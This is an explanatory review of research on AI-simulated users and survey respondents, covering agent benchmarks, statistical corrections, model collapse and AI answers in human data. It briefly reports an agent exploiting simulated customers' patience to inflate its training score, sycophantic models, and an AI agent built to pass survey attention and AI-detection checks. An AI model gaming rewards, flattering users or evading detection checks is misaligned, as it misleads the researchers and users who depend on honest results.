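An agent's score can change a great deal depending on which model plays the customer. A GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67% of τ-bench's shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent scored between 0.64 and 0.80 depending on the simulated customer.

Zhou and colleagues think simulators make the agent's job easier by cooperating too much and giving all the information at once. In *UserProxyBench*, revealing information too early was indeed the most common fault in simulated customers, but agents succeeded slightly less often (by 4 percentage points) in those conversations. When the customer strayed from the goal, success fell by 52 points. Because the most common fault hardly affects an agent's score, the score is a poor guide to whether the customer was realistic.

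Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training may work better. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on 13 kinds of realistic behavior, including difficult ones, and raised its score on a similar index from 73.9 to 80.2.

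### Training on simulated conversations

Simulated customers who never give up are a particular problem in training because they can teach an agent to ask too many questions. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks after asking two questions and 90% after asking eight. If the simulated customer answers everything, training favors eight questions. But if 10% of real customers leave at each question, only 43% remain after eight, and the agent completes 0.43 × 90% ≈ 39% of tasks. With two questions, it would complete 0.81 × 70% ≈ 57%. The agent has learned to exploit the simulated customer's patience, and its training score doesn't account for the real customers who would leave.

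Simulated conversations can also teach useful habits. Ordinary preference training rewards each reply separately, which encourages an assistant to guess what the user wants instead of asking. Wu and colleagues score a reply by what happens next. They have GPT-4o mini play the user for a few more turns, repeat this several times, and give the reply the average of

task success − length penalty + AI judge's rating of the interaction

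A clarifying question achieves nothing immediately, but it can earn a high reward if it leads to a better result later.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original Llama, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

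*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit from using an assistant model to play the user. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants on similar writing tasks. Training against the assistant model playing the user raised the trained assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time.

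Another copy of the assistant trained against a simulated user that had learned from WildChat, much as UserLM did. People preferred this copy to the untrained version 58.1% of the time. Simulated users of this kind may work much better for open-ended conversation than for customer service tasks that involve exact facts.

The two studies used different starting models, rewards and ways of collecting people's opinions, so it isn't clear why only Wu and colleagues succeeded with a role-playing user. Suh and colleagues suggest an easy check for problems, which is to test the assistant with a simulated user it didn't train with. Their assistant trained with a role-playing user fell to 72.9 when tested with the WildChat-trained user, while the other assistant scored 82.5. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found no lasting drop of this kind. Its agents at first did better with the simulator they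 had trained with, but the differences were within the noise and disappeared with more training.

### Where simulated users are good enough

Simulated users have proved adequate for narrow tasks with clear instructions. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators who knew customer service found that the simulated customer made an error that could ruin the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect. Simulated users this reliable can test whether an agent finds the right record or obeys a policy, but they don't show that it does equally well with people. Even in *AppWorld-UL*, the same agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5, so developers should use the same simulated user for every agent they compare.

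Simulated users could still rank agents correctly even if they inflated every agent's score. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could test this, because each study had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Those people should vary in dialect and age, since an agent that works well for one group may fail much more often for another.

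## How can a few human answers correct many simulated ones?

A researcher can ask some real people the same question, measure the error in the simulated answers, and subtract it. This gives an unbiased estimate even if the simulator is poor. But it reduces the number of people needed only if the simulator can predict how individuals differ, which current simulators usually do badly. In tests on survey questions, the reduction has mostly been below 15%.

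### Why pooling the answers fails

Suppose a city wants to know what share of residents support a new bus lane, and the true share is 50%. It asks 400 randomly chosen residents, and 48% say yes. A model then simulates the answers of 10,000 other residents from their demographic records, and 60% of the simulated answers are yes.

Treating all 10,400 answers as one survey gives 59.5%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The 400 people alone give 48%, with a margin of 4.9 points. The pooled estimate is further from the true value, which falls outside its margin of error.

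The pooled margin is too narrow because the usual formula doesn't account for the mistakes all the simulated answers share. Detailed profiles don't solve this. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 about 127,000 characters on each person, but the uncorrected digital twins still produced substantially biased estimates in two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy.

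### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, treat a model's outputs as predictions to check against real data. In the example, the city would also simulate the 400 people it has already asked. If 59% of those simulated answers are yes, the real figure is 11 points lower than the simulated one for the same people. The corrected estimate for the whole city is 60 − 11 = 49%. In general,

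estimate = *f̄*<sub>N</sub> + (*ȳ*<sub>n</sub> − *f̄*<sub>n</sub>)

where *f̄*<sub>N</sub> is the average simulated answer for the *N* people nobody asked, and *ȳ*<sub>n</sub> and *f̄*<sub>n</sub> are the average human and simulated answers for the *n* people who took part.

If the simulator's answers are too high by *b* on average, the first term is too high by *b* and the term in brackets is too low by *b*, so the errors cancel however large *b* is. For example, a program that always answers yes would give 100 + (48 − 100) = 48%, the same estimate as the 400 people's answers give on their own.

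The errors cancel only if the simulator's average error is the same for the people who answered as for everyone else, which random selection ensures. Suppose half of the city's residents drive, and the simulator overstates support by 20 points among drivers but is right about everyone else. Its average error is 10 points. If only a quarter of the people who answer are drivers, the city will measure an error of 5 points, and its corrected estimate will still be 5 points too high. The simulator also must not be trained on the 400 answers, or it would look more accurate for those people than it is for others.

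Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and works with any prediction model.

### How many people a simulation is worth

The basic formula can make an estimate less precise. When simulated answers have little to do with real ones, subtracting them mostly adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the simulated answers a weight λ:

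estimate = *ȳ*<sub>n</sub> + λ(*f̄*<sub>N</sub> − *f̄*<sub>n</sub>)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*y*) − 2λ Cov(*y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*)] / *n*

This variance is smallest when λ = Cov(*y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), where it equals (1 − *r*²) Var(*y*)/*n*. Here *r* is the correlation between people's real answers and their simulated ones. The effective sample size is the number of people an ordinary survey would need to reach the same variance, which is *n*/(1 − *r*²). For 400 people, a correlation of 0.2 gives 400/0.96 ≈ 417, and a correlation of 0.6 gives 400/0.64 = 625.

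The table shows the margin of error in the bus lane example, with 10,000 simulated residents.

| Method | Margin if *r* = 0.2 | Margin if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Simulated answers at full weight | 6.2 points | 4.5 points |
| Simulated answers at the best weight | 4.8 points | 4.0 points |

Most of the simulators tested so far are closer to the first column. The Columbia digital twins' average correlation of about 0.2 would make 400 people only as informative as about 417. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that a model has to explain half of the variation in people's answers to halve the number of people needed, which means a correlation of about 0.71. For 500 people to be as informative as 2,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.87.

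With this formula, a simulator can be useful even if its answers are 20 points too high or exaggerate every difference, because the correction removes the first fault and the weight compensates for the second. But a simulator with exactly the right percentages can be useless. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly swapping simulated answers among people would leave every average unchanged but destroy all information about individuals.

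The predictions can also come from a regression on age, education and party, so the fair test of a simulator is how much it adds to a regression the researcher could run anyway.

A different approach adds simulated answers to the human ones but limits how many are used. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) describes how to choose the number and weight of simulated answers so that confidence intervals remain valid. Its test on an opinion survey used at most 200 simulated answers per question.

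### Labels and experiments

Researchers who use a model to label texts can apply the same correction. In design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, people label a random subset of the texts, each chosen with a known probability π. The method then replaces the model's label *f* with

*f* + (*y* − *f*)/π

for each text that has a human label *y*, and keeps *f* for the rest. If people label a tenth of the texts, each correction counts ten times, since it stands for nine similar texts that nobody checked. A regression on the corrected labels avoids the bias that lets fairly accurate labels produce false findings. For a simple average, this is prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1, as Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*.

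*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the method to studies of human behavior. It treats model predictions as potentially informative observations and human answers as the gold standard. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from econometrics. If a study has no human answers, its estimates are valid only if the model reproduces people's behavior without error. The practical solution is to collect some human answers and use simulated subjects to supplement human subjects rather than replace them.

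van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, adapt the correction to randomized experiments and derive estimates of the treatment effect that are unbiased even in small samples. In one version, the model predicts each unasked person's answer both with and without the treatment, and the researcher averages the differences. The real participants then supply a separate correction for each condition. Predicting both answers for the same person helps because whatever makes that person's answers generally high or low largely cancels out.

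The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) works through an example with a $5,000 budget, where human answers cost $5 each and predictions cost one cent. The best design combines answers from 970 people with predictions for another 7,500. It is as precise as an ordinary experiment with about 1,900 people, although the same budget would pay for only 1,000. But the example uses made-up data, in which the predictions correlate with the human answers at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other.

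Wang and colleagues found much lower correlations in real experiments, using GPT-4.1 mini to play digital twins in 12 classic tests of judgment. These correlations measure how well a simulator predicts who will answer higher or lower than other people in the same condition, and don't reflect how well it predicts the difference between conditions. In a test of how wording affects choices, the twins seemed to replicate the human effect reasonably well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for humans), but the correlation within conditions was 0.003.

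The median correlation across the 12 tests was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, in a test where the twins' average effect pointed in the wrong direction. Even that correlation would reduce the variance by only 6.7%. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited 90% of its planned sample. This would take a correlation of about 0.32, and the twins failed in all 500 random trials of every test.

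A second test gave the twins a better chance, because Democrats and Republicans answered questions about how the two parties see each other, and the model had each person's party affiliation. GPT-5.4 did best of six models, with an average correlation of 0.22, and no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

### Savings on real surveys

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on the dietary survey from Gligorić's example and on two Pew questions, with 100 human answers to each. The table shows results from small models and GPT-4o mini, using personas based on people's earlier answers.

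| Question | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories eaten in a day | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Standard of living compared with parents' | 50% | 4% | 6% |
| Supreme Court justices' impartiality | 20% | 8% | 1% |

Most of the large drop in error came from the 100 people, whose answers would have given an unbiased estimate without any simulation. The last column shows what the simulation added. At best, it made the estimate from 100 people as precise as one from 114 people without simulation. Choosing the weight well was essential. The best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question. With a weight of 1, every simulation method reduced precision, making the estimate only as precise as one from 27 to 86 people without simulation.

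In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found even smaller gains across many questions. The weighted correction reduced average squared error by 3.6% on the data behind the Columbia twins and by 1.5% on the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first dataset and 40 of 133 in the second, so the best estimates for those questions used only the human answers.

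Varying the number of people who answer each question improved the results further. If all questions cost the same and matter equally, the number of people per question should be proportional to √*A*, where *A* is the variance left after the correction. With *A* at 0.25 for one question and 0.09 for another, a budget of 800 answers should be split 500 to 300. A second model, trained on past surveys, predicts *A* before anyone answers the new questions. Together with the correction, this reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, compared with asking the same number of people every question and ignoring the language model. Some of this gain probably doesn't depend on simulation, since it makes sense even without simulated answers to ask more people about subjects on which they disagree more.

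### Dividing human answers between training and correction

Human answers can also be used to train the simulator, which should make its answers correlate more strongly with people's. But an answer used for training can't also provide an unbiased measure of the trained model's error.

With 1,000 human answers to the dietary question, Krsteski and colleagues got the least bias by using 200 for training and 800 for correction. Larger training shares made the estimate more precise but also more biased, and the results became less certain. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction.

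*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) works out the best split of human answers between training and correction by estimating how quickly more training data improves the model. It also trains the model to minimize the variance of its errors instead of the average squared error, because the later correction removes any constant error. For example, a model that is always exactly two points too high has a larger average squared error than one that is randomly one point too high or too low, but after correction the first is perfect and the second is still noisy. On a dataset of wine reviews, this training method cut the final estimate's variance by 22% to 42% compared with ordinary training.

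The full method needed 48% to 54% fewer human ratings than a simple average did. This is by far the largest saving among these tests, but it is probably weak evidence about opinion surveys, because a written wine review usually reveals much of what its author thought of the wine.

Researchers can avoid a fixed split between training and correction data by training on one part, correcting with another, and then swapping them. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found this method consistently more powerful than setting some answers aside for training.

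Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and train a small program to correct its answers. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) give this program several simulated answers to each question instead of one, so it can also use the variation among them. The program reduced the error in predicting individual answers by 24% on the Columbia data and 27% on Pew questions. The method doesn't provide a valid margin of error, but a researcher could use its output as the predictions in prediction-powered inference, with fresh human answers for the correction.

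### What the correction still needs

Each new question needs its own human answers. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that a company can reuse a correction from earlier experiments only if the relationship between predictions and human behavior stays the same. A new product feature can change that relationship, and researchers would have to collect human data to find out whether it has. Moving a correction to a different population carries a similar risk. When Wang and colleagues tried this with weights estimated from small samples, the result was often less precise than the human answers alone.

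The correction helps small groups little because it depends on how many of their own members answered. If 20 of the city's 400 respondents are over 80, the margin of error for that group is about 22 points, and a correlation of 0.6 reduces it only to about 18. Applying the whole population's correction to every group can make some estimates worse. In the dietary survey, Krsteski and colleagues found that this reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

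A biased human sample is harder to fix. If the people who answer differ from the rest only in known ways, such as age, weighting their answers can compensate. Tigre and Souto (2026) combine such weights with simulated answers in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* Their method requires a list of everyone invited, a record of who responded, and some chance of a response from every kind of person. When these conditions held and they had correctly modeled either who responds or how people answer, the bias was small. However, some of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

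When people's answers affected whether they responded, the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Suppose supporters of the bus lane are twice as likely as opponents to respond to the city's survey. If true support is 50%, about 67% of respondents will say yes. If the simulator's answers don't distinguish supporters from opponents, the correction will move its estimate to 67% as well, and a larger simulation will not reveal the mistake.

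## What happens when models learn from simulated preferences?

When simulated preferences replace human ones in training, later models can become more uniform and get inflated scores from related models used as judges. A steady supply of new human answers limits the loss of variety, but AI answers now turn up in data that researchers collect from people. The idea that using these models makes people's own opinions more alike is still mostly conjecture.

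All of these are cases of circularity, in which a model's own output, or that of a related model, serves as the human evidence for training or judging it. It can arise through four loops:

- A judge scores a model that learned from the judge's own answers or from those of a related model.
- Each generation of models learns from answers that the previous generation wrote.
- Data that are supposed to come from people contain AI answers.
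- People's views shift as they use a model, and the next model learns from those views.

### Judges that score their own students

Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's answers, then use a strong model to judge the result. If the teacher and the judge are the same model, the judge may favor its student, much as some judges favor their own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller base models on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another.

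Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and in 40% when Gemini does. The student's average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 20% above that average. The same is true of Gemini and its student, so the leakage score for the pair is 20%. The table gives the actual scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with teachers and judges from OpenAI and Google.

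| How the judge is related to the author of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

Results varied across pairs, and between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 the score was close to zero for both kinds of student. The score only measures how much two judges disagree about the students, so it could be near zero because both judges are unbiased or because both favor the same style.

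In this test, at least, AI feedback caused much less leakage than AI-written answers did. The leakage score was 23.6% when students copied the teacher's answers, but 5.2% when they learned first from human-written examples and then from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges were about as accurate as guessing at recognizing their own student's answers, but a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing an unrelated judge, but only if it knows which models wrote the training data, which companies often don't disclose.

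### Models that learn from their predecessors

Suppose 1% of people hold an unusual opinion, and a model expresses it in exactly 1% of its answers. If the next model learns from 100 of those answers, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance that none of them expresses the opinion. In that case, neither the next model nor its successors can learn it.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of degeneration model collapse. Rare answers disappear first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. A model that is too simple, or a training method that fits the data badly, can make the problem worse. But chance alone is enough to cause it, because if every generation learns only from a limited sample of its predecessor's answers, all the answers eventually become the same.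 An answer's chance of being the one that survives equals its original share, so if the split were 60/40, the minority answer would become the only one 40% of the time.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting the real Wikipedia text. The decline was minor when the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in each round's training data.

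Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier studies had discarded the old data in every round, whereas on the internet new text accumulates alongside the old. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. The error rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to it.

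They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the data added in round *i* make up 1/*i* of the total, so their noise adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error as it would with replacement. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

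*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, even if its error stays bounded. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a second remedy, adding new real data in every round. New data has a further advantage for opinions, because old survey answers record only what people thought at the time.

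### When every round favors the same answers

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, and each model exaggerates the majority's lead by raising the odds of the majority answer to the power 1.2. Sampling at a temperature of about 0.83 would have this effect. After one round, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5<sup>1.2</sup> ≈ 1.63, or about a 62/38 split. The table shows how the training data change under four policies.

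| What the next model learns from | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's answers | 73/27 | 92/8 | 100/0 |
| 90% model answers, 10% new human answers | 70/30 | 80/20 | 90/10 |
| 50% model answers, 50% new human answers | 62/38 | 62/38 | 62/38 |
| The original human answers and an equal batch from every model so far | 63/37 | 65/35 | 100/0 |

Accumulation, in the last row, works well for a long time, and the split would be only about 71/29 even after a hundred rounds. But the minority answer's share keeps falling, because each new batch leans toward the majority answer and the human share of the data keeps shrinking. Only a constant share of new human answers stops the drift, and a tenth is too little to keep the split close to the real one.

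Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a more realistic kind of selection. Image generators such as Midjourney produce several pictures for each request, and users pick the one they like best. The chosen pictures end up in public datasets, where later models learn from them. In the theory, a model produces *K* outputs, and a person picks one with probability proportional to *w* = exp(*r*), where *r* is the output's reward. The next model learns only from the chosen outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

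E<sub>t+1</sub>[*w*] ≥ E<sub>t</sub>[*w*] + (1 − 1/*K*) × Var<sub>t</sub>(*w*)/*w*<sub>max</sub>

where *t* is the round and *w*<sub>max</sub> is the highest value of *w* that the first model can produce. As long as some outputs have a higher reward than others, the average of *w* rises. It can't rise above *w*<sub>max</sub>, so the variance has to shrink to zero. With a large *K*, retraining for *t* rounds has the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from the original model. Simply publishing people's favorites can therefore train later models on their preferences without anybody building a reward model.

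Under the theorem, differences in reward vanish, but some variety can remain, because outputs that tie for the highest reward survive in their original proportions. In practice, a reward model may give different scores to outputs that people like equally. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers to open-ended requests. Reward models and AI judges matched the average ratings less well among answers of similar quality, and also where people disagreed. Some of this is expected, since correlations usually fall when the scores cover a narrower range. But if people like two answers equally and the reward model scores one slightly higher, repeated selection will eventually remove the other.

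Ferbach and colleagues showed this narrowing in a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. When selection favored airplanes, they dominated within ten rounds. In a second test, selection favored pictures that an image classifier could identify with confidence. Although this rule did not specify a category, some categories still grew at the expense of others. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still improved.

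Their guarantee that models will stay close to the original data applies when selected outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, or less than a quarter for a generator that offers four pictures at a time. The guarantee also depends on people choosing honestly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from deliberately misleading selections.

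### AI answers in human data

Adding human data works only if the data come from people. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that gave coherent answers to online surveys and passed the study's attention checks and AI detection tests. This showed that survey fraud of this kind was possible, but not that it was common.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated how often AI agents might be answering surveys. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. These five relied on typing patterns, hidden instructions that only software would read, and tasks that AI does suspiciously well. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms.

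| Source of the answers | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Some of the online participants who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. But the tests could also miss a very good agent. An expert who knew all the tests built one that Zhang and colleagues never detected, though it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Agents whose designers didn't know the tests failed them every time.

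The suspected AI answers changed the survey's results. Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than those who passed did, with an average of 2.47 compared with 1.04. Before the researchers removed the respondents who failed, Mechanical Turk users seemed far more accepting of AI than the people tested in person. Afterward, the difference was no longer significant.

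These tests are designed to detect agents that complete a whole survey. They may miss people who ask a chatbot for help with a single answer, which could be the bigger problem for written responses and preference judgments. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Veselovsky and colleagues, in which up to 24% of crowd workers used language models despite being explicitly asked not to. In a pilot on Prolific, the platform with the lowest failure rate in the table, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying a question doesn't prove that someone used AI, but many of the answers looked machine-written, including one that contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do."

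False survey answers were a problem even without AI. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 11,114 people who had volunteered for online polls. The survey included four questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station or using a social media platform Pew had made up. About 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. Pew ran the survey in November 2024 and identified only 1% of the open-ended answers as probably written by AI, so most of these respondents were probably people rushing to collect a reward, or simpler programs.

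Removing respondents who failed these questions cut the share who said yes to almost everything from 7% to 1%. Matching names and addresses to voter records made this problem worse, because many honest people declined to give their details. Pew recruits its own survey panel by random sampling offline, which it says largely avoids the problem.

Respondents who claimed to be Hispanic or under 30 were especially likely to fail the trap questions, and many had probably lied about their ethnicity or age too. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) warns that fake respondents have become more sophisticated and harder to remove, and that they particularly distort estimates for these two groups. A researcher who checks simulated young or Hispanic respondents against an online survey may therefore be using some of the survey's least reliable data.

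AI answers in human survey data also weaken the statistical corrections that depend on that data. Suppose true support for a policy is 50% and a simulation puts it at 60%. If a fifth of the "human" answers come from a similar model, the survey will show 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52%. The researcher will measure an error of 8 points instead of 10 and correct the estimate only to 52%. Surveying more people on the same platform won't remove the remaining 2-point error.

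### Do people's views narrow too?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models and their users could reinforce each other's beliefs until a population settles on a false one. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity by making private measurements and consulting an AI that combines everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

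If there are *N* − 1 people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group fails to reach the true value whenever

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Beyond it, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so the early errors eventually outweigh everything people learn later. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the final error, which could be small. It also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member less as a group grows, and that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge work against lock-in.

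They also simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, who discussed four subjects from a Reddit debating forum. The agents' views converged near one extreme or the other on every subject. This is weak evidence about people. Simulated people already tend to be too similar to each other, so the agents might have converged more because of the model than because of the feedback loop.

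The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of WildChat conversations and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after a switch, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The drops could also reflect people using the new versions for different tasks, and the researchers say they don't know the cause.

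Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are by giving 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25. They drew 50 answers per request from each model and compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity within a model was above 0.8 for 79% of the requests, and the average between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river. Combining several companies' models may therefore add less variety than expected.

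Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% still described time as a river. Asking for unusual imagery made the wording more varied but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

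Neither study shows that models' answers are less varied than people's, and people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

The evidence for changes in how people speak and think is more direct. Rilla and colleagues cite one line of research which found that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release, and another which found that brief use of a language model reduced the variety of people's ideas and hurt their performance when they later worked without it. These results support the claim that models influence people. A feedback loop would also require later models to learn the changed language or ideas and amplify them, which is harder to test.

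*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' theory to preferences that change along with the model. Preferences can then drift, in addition to the risk that outputs lose variety. Real data can still stabilize the process, and the choice of data partly determines where it settles. Developers who keep adding human answers to prevent collapse are therefore also choosing whose preferences later models will preserve.

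## May simulated people take the place of participants and stakeholders?

Simulated people can replace participants when a researcher needs only a prediction and can check it against real answers. They can't replace people who have a right to be heard in a decision, because even a perfect prediction doesn't give them the chance to refuse, object or change the question.

The debate often mixes two issues: whether simulated answers are good evidence about people, and whether some people have a claim to be asked. To separate them, suppose a city planning a bus lane had a program that always gave the answer each resident would give. Objections about accuracy would no longer apply, and any that remained would concern something the city owes its residents.

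### Simulated answers as evidence

Dillion and colleagues made an early case in 2023 for replacing some human participants with models, after finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. They expected models to be useful only for certain topics, tasks, samples and stages of research. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic, but they name five problems that researchers have to solve. Too little diversity, bias in simulating particular groups, and poor generalization to unfamiliar questions have come up in many tests. Removing stereotypes can make the bias worse. For example, about 90% of the heads of America's largest companies were men in 2024, so a model that assumes an even split will simulate executives badly. The other two problems are sycophancy, in which a model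 gives answers that seem likely to please the user, and alienness, in which it matches human answers through a process unlike human thought.

Anthis and colleagues think current models are good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes do less harm. Complete studies would come later, including some that nobody could run on people, such as a test of a major change in government policy.

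A perfect simulator would solve all of these problems except possibly alienness, since a program could give every answer people would give through a process unlike human thinking. That would matter to a psychologist studying how people reason, but not to a company choosing between two shampoo labels.

Harding and colleagues replied to Dillion and colleagues that human participants remain indispensable. Crockett and Messeri warn of "illusions of generalizability", in which researchers believe their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, a psychologist who has tested only American students might add simulated farmers from Kenya and Peru. The study would look more international but contain no new information from either country.

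A perfect simulator would remove this problem too, but nobody could know they had one without comparing its answers with real people's, and they would have to keep doing so because opinions change. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained before 2018, which would not predict how social media users' concerns about privacy shifted after March of that year.

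Anthis and colleagues point out that human data have faults too. People who decline to take part differ from those who agree, and participants often give answers that make them look good. This is a fair criticism of surveys but a weak argument for simulation, because researchers build and check simulations with the same flawed answers.

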